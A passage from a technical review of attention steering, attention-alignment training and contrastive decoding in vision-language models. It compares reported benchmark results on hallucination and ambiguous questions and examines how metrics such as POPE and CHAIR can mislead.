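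The pattern was reversed on AQuA, where between 58.2% and 83.0% of errors occurred even though the classifier was right. In Molmo2, for example, 117 of 141 errors were of this kind, and a perfect gate added only about three points. The prompt and the vector often failed to produce a list when one was needed, or to prevent one when it wasn't.

Few replies were degenerate, which the researchers defined as containing the same four-token sequence at least eight times. The highest rate with the classifier gate was 3.8%, for Qwen3-VL on ClearVQA, compared with 5.8% for the same model when steering was always positive. This measure catches only heavy repetition, and steering has caused other side effects in text-only models.

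A more serious problem is that a reply can list several objects and describe them wrongly. An annotator checked 50 of each model's replies to ambiguous AQuA questions against the images. Depending on the model, 26 to 31 replies listed several objects without a factual error and another 9 to 16 did so with at least one, so about a fifth to two-fifths of the lists were partly wrong. A user who reads "the left sofa is square and the right one is round" learns that the question was ambiguous, but may still get a false answer.

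The annotator rated only AmbiSteer's replies, so it is unclear whether steering caused these errors. The models might describe several objects just as inaccurately without it. But one would expect such errors if the vector encourages the model to list objects without helping it see them.

### How much each part contributes

Averaged over the six rows of the table, behavioural accuracy was 61.6% with the prompt alone, 59.0% with the prompt and steering, 77.0% with the classifier gate and 87.7% with the perfect gate. Steering makes the models ask or list more often, but without detection the increase is almost as large where they shouldn't, so the gain in accuracy depends on the classifier.

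It is harder to tell whether the method needs steering as well, because there is no comparison with a gated prompt, where the model receives the instruction only when the classifier predicts an ambiguous question. The results for Qwen3-VL on ClearVQA allow a rough estimate. With the prompt alone, the model asked for clarification on 44% of ambiguous questions, and its accuracy of 63.0% implies that it also asked on about 18% of clear ones. If the classifier is right 77% of the time on both kinds, a model with a gated prompt would ask on about 34% of ambiguous questions and 4% of clear ones, for an accuracy of 65%, compared with 73.8% for gated steering. This estimate assumes that the model never asks without the prompt and that the classifier's errors are unrelated to the model's.

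By this estimate, steering adds about nine points. But the prompt in the experiment was conditional ("If the question is ambiguous..."), while a gated prompt could use the direct instruction "Ask which one the user means". If the model always followed it, accuracy would equal the classifier's, which is 77.2% on ClearVQA. The direct instruction might therefore work as well as steering, and it would also work in closed models if someone trained a separate classifier. Until someone tests it, we won't know whether steering is better than prompting.

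On average, the details of the vector matter less than the gate. With the gate, steering only layer 21 gave a mean accuracy of 78.2%, about the same as steering five layers. Free-form vectors were worse overall, at 71.6% over five layers and 70.9% over one. But they were much better for Molmo2 on AQuA, reaching 87.7% over five layers against 74.7% for the multiple-choice vectors, which come from a cleaner contrast.

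How steering compares with training is also unsettled. Jian and colleagues' precision and recall imply that their trained 13-billion-parameter model asked for clarification on 54% of ambiguous questions and about 3.5% of clear ones, which gives a behavioural accuracy of about 75%. AmbiSteer scored a similar 73–75% on ClearVQA, but with newer models and a relabelled selection of the questions. Riedler and colleagues did not run trained and steered models on the same test.

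These results measure acknowledgement but not consistency. A gate that reverses the sign of α could even make a model less consistent. If a synonym moved a question from just above the classifier's threshold to just below it, the steering would switch from encouraging a clarifying question to suppressing one. The text cues in AQuA make this plausible, but none of the reported tests used several wordings of the same question.

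### Steering once, before the first word

AmbiSteer changes hidden states at each step of the answer. In *Prefill-Time Intervention for Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose intervening only once, during prefill. In this stage, before writing anything, the model processes the image and prompt and caches the keys and values for every position. It then attends to this cache as it generates each word, so a single change to the cache can affect the whole reply.

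Their aim is to reduce hallucination, and all their tests use benchmarks of that kind, not ambiguous inputs. The steering vectors come from 100 photographs. For each one, the researchers ran the model on a version that showed only the marked object and on another that showed only the background. The average difference between the cached keys gave one vector, and the difference between the cached values gave another. During use, they add these to the image tokens in every layer:

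K′ = K + λₖSₖ

V′ = V + λᵥSᵥ

The vectors Sₖ and Sᵥ point from background to object, and λₖ and λᵥ set the strength. The keys affect where later words attend, and the values affect what they copy. The method also edits the last text token, using vectors based on the difference between a caption's object words and its other words.

When LLaVA-1.5 writes a long description, the share of its attention that goes to the image normally declines. The edit to the keys slowed this decline, and its effect grew as the text got longer. Attention within the image also moved from the background towards objects. This shift is less obvious from the formula, because adding the same vector to every image key boosts them all equally for a given query, which should not favour one region over another. The shift may come from the rescaling that Zhang and colleagues apply afterwards, or from changes in the queries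 of later words.

The table compares the share of captions with a hallucinated object (CHAIRs) for this method and two others, VTI and VISTA, which steer hidden states throughout the reply. The models always chose the most probable next word.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen-VL-Chat | DeepSeek-VL-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 47.4% | 39.6% | 25.8% |
| VTI | 35.4% | 29.2% | 24.0% |
| VISTA | 20.4% | 39.0% | 22.2% |
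| Prefill-Time Intervention | 15.4% | 20.6% | 19.2% |

Zhang and colleagues argue that acting early prevents a first mistake from leading to others. They report that steering throughout the reply reduced the number of hallucinations but increased the proportion that followed from an earlier one. But the comparison can't isolate the effect of timing, because their method also uses different vectors and edits the cache instead of the hidden states. In LLaVA-1.5, most of the benefit came from editing the image tokens. Editing only these lowered CHAIRs to 16.8%, while editing only the last text token lowered it to 40.8%.

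The single edit increased the time per word by at most 2%, compared with 6–8% for VTI and 34–64% for VISTA. Part of the drop in hallucination may come from more cautious captions, since LLaVA-1.5's F1 score for named objects fell from 75.3 to 72.7. On adversarial POPE questions, its accuracy rose by only two points.

A vector that favours objects over background gives a model no reason to ask which sofa the user means, since all the sofas are objects. The same is true of the duck-rabbit drawing, where both readings belong to the same object. The timing could still be useful for ambiguous questions. A model's first few words probably determine whether it asks or answers, so a vector that promotes asking may be needed only at the start. Steering only then might avoid some of the repetition that AmbiSteer produces, but neither team tested this.

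## Training a model to place its attention differently

Instead of editing attention during every reply, developers can train a model to place its attention differently. The fine-tuning on ClearVQA and AQuA rewarded certain kinds of reply, and trained layer fusion changed the image features, but neither specified where the model should attend. An attention-alignment loss does. In general form it is

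L = L_language + λ·D(A_model, A_target)

L_language is the ordinary training loss, which is low when the model gives the correct words a high probability. A_target is a map of how much attention each image patch should receive, A_model is the model's own map for the same input, and D is a distance between the two maps. The weight λ sets how much this distance contributes to the total loss. If λ is too small, the target has little effect, and if it is too large, the model learns to match the target at the expense of its answers. The target is needed only during training.

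Drawing accurate target maps by hand is slow, so the methods below get their targets from other models or from the model itself. Tests of these methods used inputs with one right answer.

### Target regions from automatic segmentation

*Focus on What Matters* (Chang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces A3Tune for medical images, because few medical datasets mark the organ or abnormality that a question is about. SAM, a general segmentation model, first divides a scan into regions without using the question. BiomedCLIP, a medical model that matches images with text, then compares each region with the question, and A3Tune keeps the four best matches. The same abdominal scan can therefore have different attention targets for questions about the liver and the spleen.

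Some of these regions are wrong. Keeping more than four of them lowered accuracy, apparently because this included irrelevant regions. On a subset with 992 training questions, replacing the automatic regions with human-drawn ones improved the results further.

A3Tune aligns only the 128 heads that give the image the largest share of their attention, since aligning more heads worked less well. Kadir and Sonntag found that such heads weren't necessary for answering questions about photographs in Qwen3-VL-8B, so a different selection might do better. If aₛ is the share of these heads' image attention that falls in region s, the alignment loss is

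L_align = Σ (1 − aₛ)²

Suppose two target regions don't overlap. If they receive 80% and 20% of the attention, the loss is 0.04 + 0.64 = 0.68. If each receives 50%, the loss is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50. The loss therefore favours an even split, which might suit a question that could refer to either of two sofas, provided both are in the target.

The training uses LoRA, which leaves the original matrices unchanged and learns small additions to them. A3Tune learns several alternative additions for the queries and keys. A small network mixes the query additions according to the question and the key additions according to the image patch.

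The table compares three versions of LLaVA-Med: one fine-tuned with ordinary LoRA, the same fine-tuned model with PAI (the attention edit described earlier) applied, and one fine-tuned with A3Tune. Closed questions are scored by accuracy, and open questions by the percentage of words in the reference answer that also appear in the reply.

| Dataset and question type | LLaVA-Med | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, with PAI | A3Tune |
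|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLAKE, open | 41.3 | 80.7 | 81.0 | 82.4 |
| SLAKE, closed | 57.8 | 82.8 | 86.8 | 86.8 |
| VQA-RAD, open | 32.5 | 33.4 | 32.1 | 37.0 |
| VQA-RAD, closed | 68.9 | 66.5 | 68.1 | 70.9 |
| PathVQA, open | 10.3 | 31.9 | 33.5 | 34.6 |
| IU-Xray, closed | 72.8 | 83.3 | 84.3 | 86.0 |

On SLAKE, most of the improvement comes from ordinary fine-tuning. Beam search raised the fine-tuned model to 86.8% on closed questions, the same as A3Tune, so A3Tune's extra gain on these questions can be achieved without it. The VQA-RAD results are better evidence for alignment, because none of the alternative decoding methods came within 1.5 points of A3Tune.

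A3Tune also improved chest X-ray reports, raising a score for their clinical content on IU-Xray from 58.4 to 63.0. In HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, a stronger medical model, the gains on SLAKE were only 1.3 points on open questions and 0.3 on closed ones.

The model's attention moved towards the regions that humans had marked. On SLAKE, the share of the marked region that received attention above a set threshold grew from 13% to 28%, so most of the region was still below the threshold.

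Chang and colleagues used a different λ for each dataset, from 0.02 to 0.12. They list only training and test sets, so they may have chosen some settings using the test questions. They also trained a separate model for each dataset, which means these results don't show how A3Tune handles unfamiliar kinds of question.

### Attention from an image generator

*Diffusion Instruction Tuning* (2025) takes its target maps from Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures from text. Stable Diffusion starts with random noise and removes it step by step, using attention to link each word of the description to parts of the emerging picture. The training method, Lavender, starts with a captioned photograph and works backwards to noise from which Stable Diffusion could recreate the photograph. It then records the attention for each word during the reconstruction and averages it over layers and steps,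 which gives a 32 × 32 map for a word such as "guitar".

A small network, the Aligner, converts the vision-language model's attention into a map of the same form as the target map, and the loss is the squared difference between the two. A low loss doesn't prove that the model's own attention has improved, because the Aligner might learn to turn a poor map into a good one. However, maps taken from the trained model mostly highlight the objects that the words name.

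One argument for these targets is that the generator's attention is more concentrated than that of vision-language models. This argument is weak because Mann and colleagues found almost no correlation between concentrated attention and correct answers. The maps also contain errors. Lavender uses a shortened reconstruction to save time, which may make the maps less accurate for rare words.

The main experiment trained Llama-3.2-11B on 130,000 examples, including captioned photographs and questions about text in images. The table gives the LoRA results on six of the benchmarks.

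| Benchmark | Original model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Lavender |
|---|---|---|---|
| DocVQA (documents) | 82.8 | 86.0 | 90.3 |
| TextVQA | 80.8 | 81.1 | 88.1 |
| HallusionBench | 36.3 | 36.6 | 41.3 |
| POPE | 86.3 | 86.9 | 88.1 |
| ScienceQA (school science) | 83.6 | 74.6 | 84.7 |
| MMMU | 48.0 | 43.7 | 46.3 |

Some of Lavender's advantage comes from preserving what the model could already do. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the model's ScienceQA score by nine points, while Lavender raised it slightly. Adding any second loss might have this effect, whatever its target. Training with attention maps from the wrong photographs would test that explanation.

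Llama-3.2-11B has eight separate layers in which text tokens attend to the image. MiniCPM-V-2.5 processes image and text tokens in one sequence, as LLaVA does, and Lavender made little difference to it. Its POPE score was 86.5 with Lavender and 86.2 with ordinary fine-tuning, and no benchmark improved by more than 4%. Most of the models discussed so far share MiniCPM-V-2.5's design, so they might also gain little.

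The out-of-distribution test used WorldMedQA-V, a set of 568 multiple-choice medical questions with images, in four languages. None of Lavender's training collections was medical, yet the score of Llama-3.2-11B rose by 68% in relative terms. A rise from 25% to 42%, for example, would be a 68% relative increase.

This kind of training can make a model worse if the dataset is small. When the researchers updated all of Llama's weights for 30 passes over a small set of captioned photographs, scores on eight benchmarks fell sharply. Training only the Aligner for the first part of the run prevented much of the drop.

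### The same question in three forms

In *Tinted Frames*, Fan, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested whether rewording a question changes a model's attention and answers. They used GPT-5.1 to write each question in three forms. For a picture of a leather chair, the three forms were an open question ("What is the material of the chair?"), a yes/no question ("Is the chair made of leather?") and a multiple-choice question with leather, fabric, wood and plastic as options. All three require the same visual information.

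Their inconsistency rate is the share of the open questions a model answers correctly for which it gets the yes/no or multiple-choice version wrong. On GQA, the rate was above 15% for Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma 3 and GLM-4.1V. On SeedBench, which covers several kinds of visual task, it reached 38% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Counting and spatial relations between objects were among the worst affected.

The rate probably overstates the effect of the question's form. Human judges checked the versions that GPT-5.1 made from open questions, and found the reference answer correct in 96.5% of the yes/no versions and 94.8% of the multiple-choice ones. Wrong reference answers could therefore account for up to about nine percentage points of the rate on GQA. The comparison is also biased because it starts from open questions the model answered correctly, so a lucky guess counts as knowledge that the model then loses.

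To compare attention, the researchers used attention rollout, which estimates how much image information reaches the answer through all the layers. In simplified form it is

R(ℓ) = (½W(ℓ) + ½I)·R(ℓ−1)

where W(ℓ) is the matrix of attention weights at layer ℓ. The identity matrix I represents what each position keeps from its own hidden state. Rollout uses only attention weights, so it can't show what the heads copy.

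In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the region relevant to the answer received 19% of the attention with open questions, about 12% with yes/no questions and 13% with multiple choice. Attention to the image as a whole was also lower with yes/no and multiple-choice questions, and more of it went to attention sinks. The early layers behaved alike for all three question types, and the difference appeared at around layers 12 to 22. Changing the question affected attention about three times as much as changing the instruction after it, such as "Answer with Yes or No". Other models showed a similar shift away from the relevant region, but yes/no questions sometimes increased Gemma 3's total attention to the image.

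The verbal cues in the duck-rabbit experiments worked almost without redirecting attention, but they left the form of the question unchanged.

### Does restoring the attention restore the answer?

Fan and colleagues then edited how Qwen2.5-VL-7B attends to the image on yes/no and multiple-choice questions, to bring it closer to how the model attends on the open version. One edit raised attention to the whole image in proportion to the difference in attention between the two forms. The other moved attention into the relevant region without changing the image's total share. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. V* is V*-Bench, the test of fine detail.

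| Edit | V*, yes/no | V*, multiple choice | GQA, both forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| More attention to the whole image | +2.7 | +1.6 | about +0.2 |
| More attention to the relevant region | +2.0 | +2.9 | about +1.3 |

The paper describes misplaced attention as the main cause of the inconsistency. These gains show that attention contributes, but they are too small to show that it is the main cause. The edits may understate its role because they restored only the size of each share, not the full pattern. But the second edit may overstate it, because the human-marked regions showed the model where the evidence was, which an open question doesn't do.

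### Learned tokens

Training avoids the need for marked regions. Fan and colleagues add eight learned vectors, which the model processes like words, between the question and the instruction. They train one set of eight for yes/no questions and another for multiple-choice questions, and add none for open questions. The model's own weights stay fixed. In Qwen3-VL-8B, each vector has 4,096 numbers, so the two sets contain 65,536 trainable numbers.

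The target is the model's own attention on the open version of the same question. The alignment loss penalises differences in total attention to the image and in how that attention is distributed. For the second part it uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions p and q are the same:

KL = Σ pⱼ log(pⱼ / qⱼ)

Suppose the model puts 60% of its image attention on the chair and 40% elsewhere when asked the open question, but 30% on the chair and 70% elsewhere when asked the yes/no version. The divergence is 0.6·ln(0.6/0.3) + 0.4·ln(0.4/0.7) ≈ 0.19. Training adjusts the learned vectors to reduce this divergence while keeping the correct answer probable.

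This kind of target repeats the model's own mistakes. To limit this, the method gives more weight to training examples where the model already assigns the correct answer a high probability. Weighting all examples equally gave lower scores on six of seven benchmarks.

After training on 10,000 examples, attention on yes/no and multiple-choice questions moved back towards the relevant region. Inconsistency on GQA generally fell across the models tested. On SeedBench, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's inconsistency fell by 20% on questions about interactions between objects and by 15% on counting questions.

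Accuracy improved less. Across five models and seven benchmarks, it rose in 27 of the 35 combinations, stayed the same in three and fell in five.

| Model | V*, before / after | POPE, before / after | HallusionBench, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 48.5 / 49.8 | 84.6 / 85.0 | 64.6 / 66.1 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 58.8 / 61.8 | 88.5 / 87.2 | 63.7 / 67.5 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 62.2 / 62.7 | 88.8 / 89.1 | 66.0 / 66.1 |
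| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 67.0 / 69.5 | 87.7 / 88.7 | 71.5 / 68.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.0 / 75.1 | 89.3 / 89.4 | 71.1 / 72.3 |

V* has only about 300 questions, so a gain of three points is about nine more correct answers. The alignment loss seems to help. Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 62.5 on four benchmarks without the learned tokens, 62.6 with tokens trained only on correct answers, and 64.0 when the alignment loss was added. But the gain depends on the number of tokens. The average fell to 62.9 with 12 tokens instead of eight.

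The study measures consistency between question formats, not between paraphrases within one format, and uses only clear images. Bistable images would need different scoring. If a model answers "a duck" to an open question about the duck-rabbit and then says "yes" to "Is this a rabbit?", the inconsistency rate includes this as an error, although both answers are defensible. With the learned tokens, the model might come to answer "no" to the second question, because the training rewards agreement with a single reference answer.

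### Putting the image into the words

A model can also learn to use the image more without a target map. Agrawal, KV and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Refining Textual Embeddings*, change the vectors that represent the words of the prompt. Their method, VisAlign, averages all the image tokens into one vector v̄, attaches it to the vector t of each word and maps the pair back to the original size:

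t′ = W·[t, v̄]

Before the first attention layer, each word vector now contains a summary of the picture. The researchers then train the model as usual so that it learns to use the new vectors.

In Video-LLaVA, a model for images and video, the image tokens' share of first-layer attention rose from 64% to 72% on one version of POPE. This share is harder to interpret than before, because a position that attends to a word now also receives image information. Accuracy on the same questions rose from 54.1% to 57.1%, compared with 54.5% for VCD, a contrastive decoding method. Combining the two methods gave 58.8%. LLaVA-1.5 improved from 69% to 71%.

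The largest reported gain was on MMVP, which tests whether models can distinguish similar pictures. Video-LLaVA's score rose from 14% to 23%, which is still below the 25% expected from random guessing. A model gets credit only when it answers both questions in a pair correctly, and each question has two options.

VisAlign makes the model worse at some visual tasks. On MME, where each category has a maximum score of 200, the score for detecting objects rose from 170 to 190 and for colour from 135 to 148. The score for judging position fell from 88 to 53, probably in part because averaging the image tokens discards their locations. Landmark recognition fell from 161 to 125, which Agrawal and colleagues attribute to weaker use of stored knowledge. On HallusionBench, accuracy rose from 32.7% to 35.6% on edited images but fell from 44.0% to 41.1% on the easier, unedited ones. Accuracy on optical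 illusions, the category closest to ambiguous pictures, fell by four to six points in both sets.

### Subtracting attention to function words

Function words, such as "the" and "of", carry grammar more than content. In *Pay Less Attention to Function Words for Free Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, Tian, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that these words can make models more vulnerable to adversarial inputs. Their method, Function-word De-Attention, computes the attention between image and text in each head as usual, then separately computes the part due to function words and subtracts it.

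On retrieval (matching pictures with captions), the method reduced the success rate of adversarial attacks on three models by an average of 18%, 13% and 53%, while performance fell by only 0.2%, 0.3% and 0.6%. On visual grounding, here the task of locating what a phrase describes, the attack success rate fell by 90% and performance rose by 0.3%.

Neither task requires the model to write an answer. Function words can also matter for ambiguity. In "What shape is this furniture?", the word "this" indicates that the user means a particular piece, and a model that gives it less weight might be less likely to ask which one.

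### Training compared with editing at inference

The trained methods differ greatly in cost and in how easily someone can undo them.

| Method | What it trains | Reported training cost | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A3Tune | Additions to the model's matrices | Four GPUs, repeated for each dataset | Remove the additions |
| Lavender with LoRA | Additions to the matrices, and the Aligner | Eight GPUs for a day, after making the target maps | Remove the additions |
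| Learned tokens | 16 vectors | One GPU for three to six hours | Leave the tokens out |
| VisAlign | The word vectors' new mapping, the projector and the language model | Both training stages of the original model | Return to the original model |

Lavender's target maps each take about 20 seconds to compute on one GPU, so computing 130,000 of them one at a time would take about 720 hours. An edit made at inference, such as PAI, avoids training, but PAI's contrastive decoding requires a second run of the model for every word. The learned tokens add only eight positions to the prompt.

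Inference edits are easier to adjust. A user can change their strength for each reply, or reverse their direction as AmbiSteer does, whereas changing λ after training has no effect. Learned tokens offer some of this flexibility because a program can include them for some questions and omit them for others.

Each new model requires a new choice of heads or strengths for inference edits, or another training run for the trained methods. There is some evidence that the trained changes generalise within one model. Lavender improved answers to medical questions without medical training data, and the learned tokens helped on several benchmarks not used in their training.

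Combining fine-tuning with an attention edit at inference doesn't always help. Chang and colleagues tested ControlMLLM, which directs a model's attention to a region marked by a person. It improved the original LLaVA-Med but made the fine-tuned version worse. An edit that corrects a model's attention before fine-tuning may therefore be unsuitable afterwards.

For ambiguous images, the choice of attention target would matter more than whether the model is trained or edited. If the target for a duck-rabbit image covered only the beak, training could strengthen the duck reading for every later user, while an edit at inference would affect only replies generated while it was switched on.

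## Side effects on answers and on text

Researchers mostly judge attention edits, steering vectors and alignment training by scores such as POPE and CHAIR. Both scores can improve for reasons unrelated to the image. On POPE, a model can score higher by raising its yes-rate, the share of questions it answers with "yes". Half of POPE's questions name an object that is present, so a model with a yes-rate of 40% must be missing some objects. Nudging it towards "yes" in doubtful cases will probably raise its accuracy.

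Studies of contrastive decoding have found this problem. Contrastive decoding changes output scores instead of hidden states, but researchers test it on the same benchmarks as internal edits. PAI and CAI, two of the attention edits described earlier, also include it as an optional part.

### How contrastive decoding raises the yes-rate

The model runs twice for every word, once with the normal input and once with an input that someone has damaged to provoke hallucinations. The method then subtracts part of the second result from the first:

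z′ = (1 + α)·z − α·z_damaged

Here z is a word's logit with the normal input. Suppose α is 1, and "broccoli" and "fork" both have a logit of 5. With the damaged image, "broccoli" drops to 2, while "fork" rises to 6 because the model now relies on word patterns learned in training. The new scores are 8 for "broccoli" and 4 for "fork".

Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) adds noise to the image, and instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) adds a misleading instruction. Self-introspective decoding (SID) leaves the input unchanged but keeps only the least important image tokens in the second run.

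*The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) compared VCD and SID with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable word. The table shows LLaVA-1.5-7B's results on two parts of POPE, which use photographs from the COCO and GQA collections.

| Questions | Greedy: accuracy / yes-rate | VCD: accuracy / yes-rate | SID: accuracy / yes-rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, random absent objects | 87.1% / 39.2% | 88.6% / 46.4% | 87.9% / 42.3% |
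| GQA, adversarial | 80.9% / 54.0% | 78.0% / 63.3% | 79.9% / 57.8% |

Both methods made the model answer "yes" more often on both sets. This helped on the first set, where it had answered "yes" too rarely, and hurt on the second, where it already did so too often. With the noisy image alone, the model answered "yes" to only 28.2% of the COCO questions, so subtracting the scores from that image shifts answers towards "yes".

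Yin and colleagues then tried two changes unrelated to vision. One added "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt, and the other switched the answer to "yes" whenever the two probabilities were close. On the random COCO questions, the prompt raised LLaVA-1.5-13B's accuracy from 86.7% to 90.2%, while VCD raised it to 89.2%.

VCD's gains on POPE didn't carry over to other tests. With greedy decoding, LLaVA-1.5-7B's perception score on MME fell from 1,475 to 1,390, and the share of captions with a hallucinated object (CHAIRs) rose from 21.6% to 25.4%.

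### One constant for every question

Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, reduced the same idea to a single number. For a yes/no question, the model's decision depends on the margin

m = logit("yes") − logit("no")

The model answers "yes" when m is positive. Contrastive decoding adds a different amount to m for each question. If that amount carries information about the image, replacing it with the same number b for every question should make the answers worse.

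The researchers tested this with LLaVA-1.5-7B on 9,000 POPE questions about COCO photographs. Greedy decoding scored 85.49%, the best contrastive method, SID, scored 85.89%, and adding a constant of +0.84 scored 86.86%. The table compares each method with a constant equal to its average effect, added to every question.

| Method | Accuracy with the method | Average effect on m | Accuracy with that average as a constant |
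|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | 85.04% | +1.23 | 86.48% |
| ICD | 85.04% | −0.25 | 84.93% |
| SID | 85.89% | +0.63 | 86.43% |

For VCD and SID, the variation between questions made the answers slightly worse. For ICD it helped by only 0.11 points, about ten questions.

A positive constant raises accuracy because the unedited model misses present objects more often than it reports absent ones. In the VCD run, the unedited model missed 1,047 of the 4,500 present objects and wrongly answered "yes" for 257 of the 4,500 absent ones. The constant can only turn "no" into "yes", so it can't remove any of the 257 hallucinations and may add more. Accuracy on a hallucination benchmark can therefore rise while the model hallucinates more often.

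Bendre and colleagues chose the best constant on the same questions they used to score it. One number can hardly overfit 9,000 questions, and the gain of 1.37 points is about 120 answers. But the constant is specific to a model and a set of questions. A positive constant would probably lower accuracy on the adversarial GQA questions, where LLaVA already answers "yes" too often. The comparison with each method's own average is fairer, because the researchers didn't tune that average for accuracy.

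They also found that the model contains information that could support a better correction. From layer 8, a linear classifier on the hidden state could tell whether the object was present, with an AUROC of 0.958. The contrastive methods barely used this information. VCD pushed 96.5% of the wrong "yes" answers further towards "yes". One reason is that the damaged run still contains much of the information about which objects are present, so subtracting that run largely cancels this information.

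### Sampling as a weak baseline

Contrastive decoding usually comes with a plausibility constraint, which discards any word whose probability is below a fraction β (usually 0.1) of the most probable word's. Yin and colleagues give an example in which LLaVA assigns 91.2% to "no" and 8.8% to "yes" when asked about a phone that isn't there. If the model samples its answer from these probabilities, it is wrong 8.8% of the time. The constraint discards everything below 9.12%, including "yes", so the answer is always "no".

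The constraint therefore makes sampling more like greedy decoding, with or without the contrast. On the GQA questions, VCD improved on plain sampling by 1.3 to 2.8 points across three models and three settings, while the constraint alone gained 1.2 to 1.6 points. Yin and colleagues conclude that the constraint accounts for nearly all of the improvement, but in their figures its share ranges from about half to nine-tenths.

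Bendre and colleagues found a similar pattern in captions. The table gives CHAIRs, where lower is better.

| Way of choosing words | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| VCD | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| SID | 51.8% | 29.6% | 33.2% |
| Sampling with the constraint only | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

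Greedy decoding, which needs no second run, did best in every model. In LLaVA, replacing VCD's contrast with random noise of similar size lowered CHAIRs from 57.2% to 51.4%. SID is a partial exception to the view that the contrast carries no useful information. Among LLaVA's ten leading candidates for each word, SID raised the scores of 58.7% of the real objects and lowered those of 61.2% of the hallucinated ones.

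### What this means for attention edits

Neither team tested attention edits, so their results don't show that these edits work by shifting the margin. An edit that brings in more evidence from the image could raise the margin when the object is present and lower it when the object is absent, which a constant shift cannot do. But a gain as small as PAI's one point on POPE could also come from a constant shift. One can check this by running the model with and without the edit, recording both margins, replacing the edit's effect with its average, and seeing whether accuracy falls.

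*Do We Really Need External Tools to Mitigate Hallucinations?* (2026) includes a simpler check of whether SIRA, a method that works inside the model, merely pushes answers towards "yes". SIRA raised the yes-rate by 2.2 to 9.8 points on every part of POPE. Accuracy rose even where the model already said "yes" more than half the time, although a mere push towards "yes" should have lowered it there. On the adversarial GQA questions, LLaVA-1.5's yes-rate went from 54.1% to 58.3% and its accuracy from 75.1% to 79.6%.

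This is better evidence than accuracy alone, but the baseline weakens it. The two figures for the unedited model are identical to those Yin and colleagues measured on the same kind of questions when LLaVA-1.5-7B sampled its answers. With greedy decoding, the same model scored 80.9% in their test, which is higher than the score with SIRA. If the baseline answers in the SIRA test were also sampled, part of the gain may come from choosing answers less randomly.

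Attention edits can also change the yes-rate directly. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026) moved attention away from the system tokens, which hold the standing instructions that precede a user's question. The edit reduced the models' bias towards "yes" but improved accuracy by only 1.01% on questions that required the answer "A" or "B". The paper attributes this to a mechanism specific to the "yes" bias. Such an edit is useful if the bias is the problem, but the resulting gain on POPE doesn't predict better answers to other kinds of questions.

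On a bistable image, a higher yes-rate could be mistaken for recognition of both readings. Suppose a model says "yes" to "Is this a duck?" and "no" to "Is this a rabbit?" An edit that makes "yes" more likely on every question might make it say "yes" to both. To find out whether the model has detected the second reading, a tester would also have to ask about an animal that the drawing doesn't support, such as a deer.

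### Captions that name fewer objects

CHAIRs, the share of captions with at least one invented object, tends to be higher for longer captions. Suppose every object a model names has an independent 10% chance of being invented. A caption naming eight objects then has a 57% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.9⁸), and a caption naming four has a 34% chance. Naming fewer objects therefore lowers CHAIRs, even though each named object is as likely to be invented as before. CHAIRi, the share of named objects that are invented, would stay at 10% in this example, but it can also fall if captions end before the least certain details.

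*Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (2026) therefore reports caption length and recall (the share of the objects in the picture that the caption names) alongside CHAIR. The method cut the average caption by about half, from 61.1 to 29.6 words, while recall fell by only about a tenth, from 0.78 to 0.70. Much of the missing text may have been padding, but it may also have described colours, positions and actions, which CHAIR doesn't count.

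To separate out the effect of caption length, the researchers limited them to 64 tokens. This shortened the unedited captions to 49.5 words on average, and the method still lowered CHAIRs from 28.0% to 21.5%. The edited captions remained shorter than the unedited ones, so length could explain part of this difference too.

A stricter control would ask the unedited model for captions as short as the edited model's. This could matter a great deal, because Li and colleagues found that the wording of the instruction alone can change CHAIRs. If an edit does no better than asking for shorter captions, asking is the simpler solution.

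An edit can reduce hallucinations without making captions less complete. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, Kim and colleagues' edit to the vision encoder lowered CHAIRi from 13.3% to 9.6%, while F1 stayed at about 74. AUE, another method, often reduces CHAIRs more but lowered F1 to 71.8. *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* (2026) compares another attention edit with PAI, VCD and two other methods at several maximum caption lengths. That edit had the lowest average hallucination rates, with only a small loss of F1.

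*Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* (2026) tested six methods, including attention edits and changes to decoding, on three 7-billion-parameter models. Lower hallucination scores on the CHAIR and AMBER benchmarks often came with less informative text. The improvements also didn't reliably carry over to MMStar, a test of general visual ability.

The researchers ran each method with the settings its developers specified, so the study doesn't show whether a weaker edit would preserve more information. Strength can change how well a method performs. For example, captions produced with PAI omitted many real objects after a small increase in strength. Tests of vision-language models that report hallucination, recall, length and general ability together at several strengths are hard to find. Such tests would let readers compare two methods at equal recall, which is fairer than comparing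 each at its lowest CHAIR score.

Omissions are a particular risk when the picture is ambiguous. An edit that makes captions more cautious could shorten "a duck, or possibly a rabbit" to "a duck". In *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a review of 116 works, Huang (2026) warns that suppressing stored knowledge on ambiguous images can remove useful inferences. If a photograph shows only a handle sticking out of a bowl of soup, knowledge about soup suggests a spoon. A method that suppresses words without direct visual support might delete "probably a spoon" from the caption, even though it is a reasonable description.

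### Fluent text and relevant text

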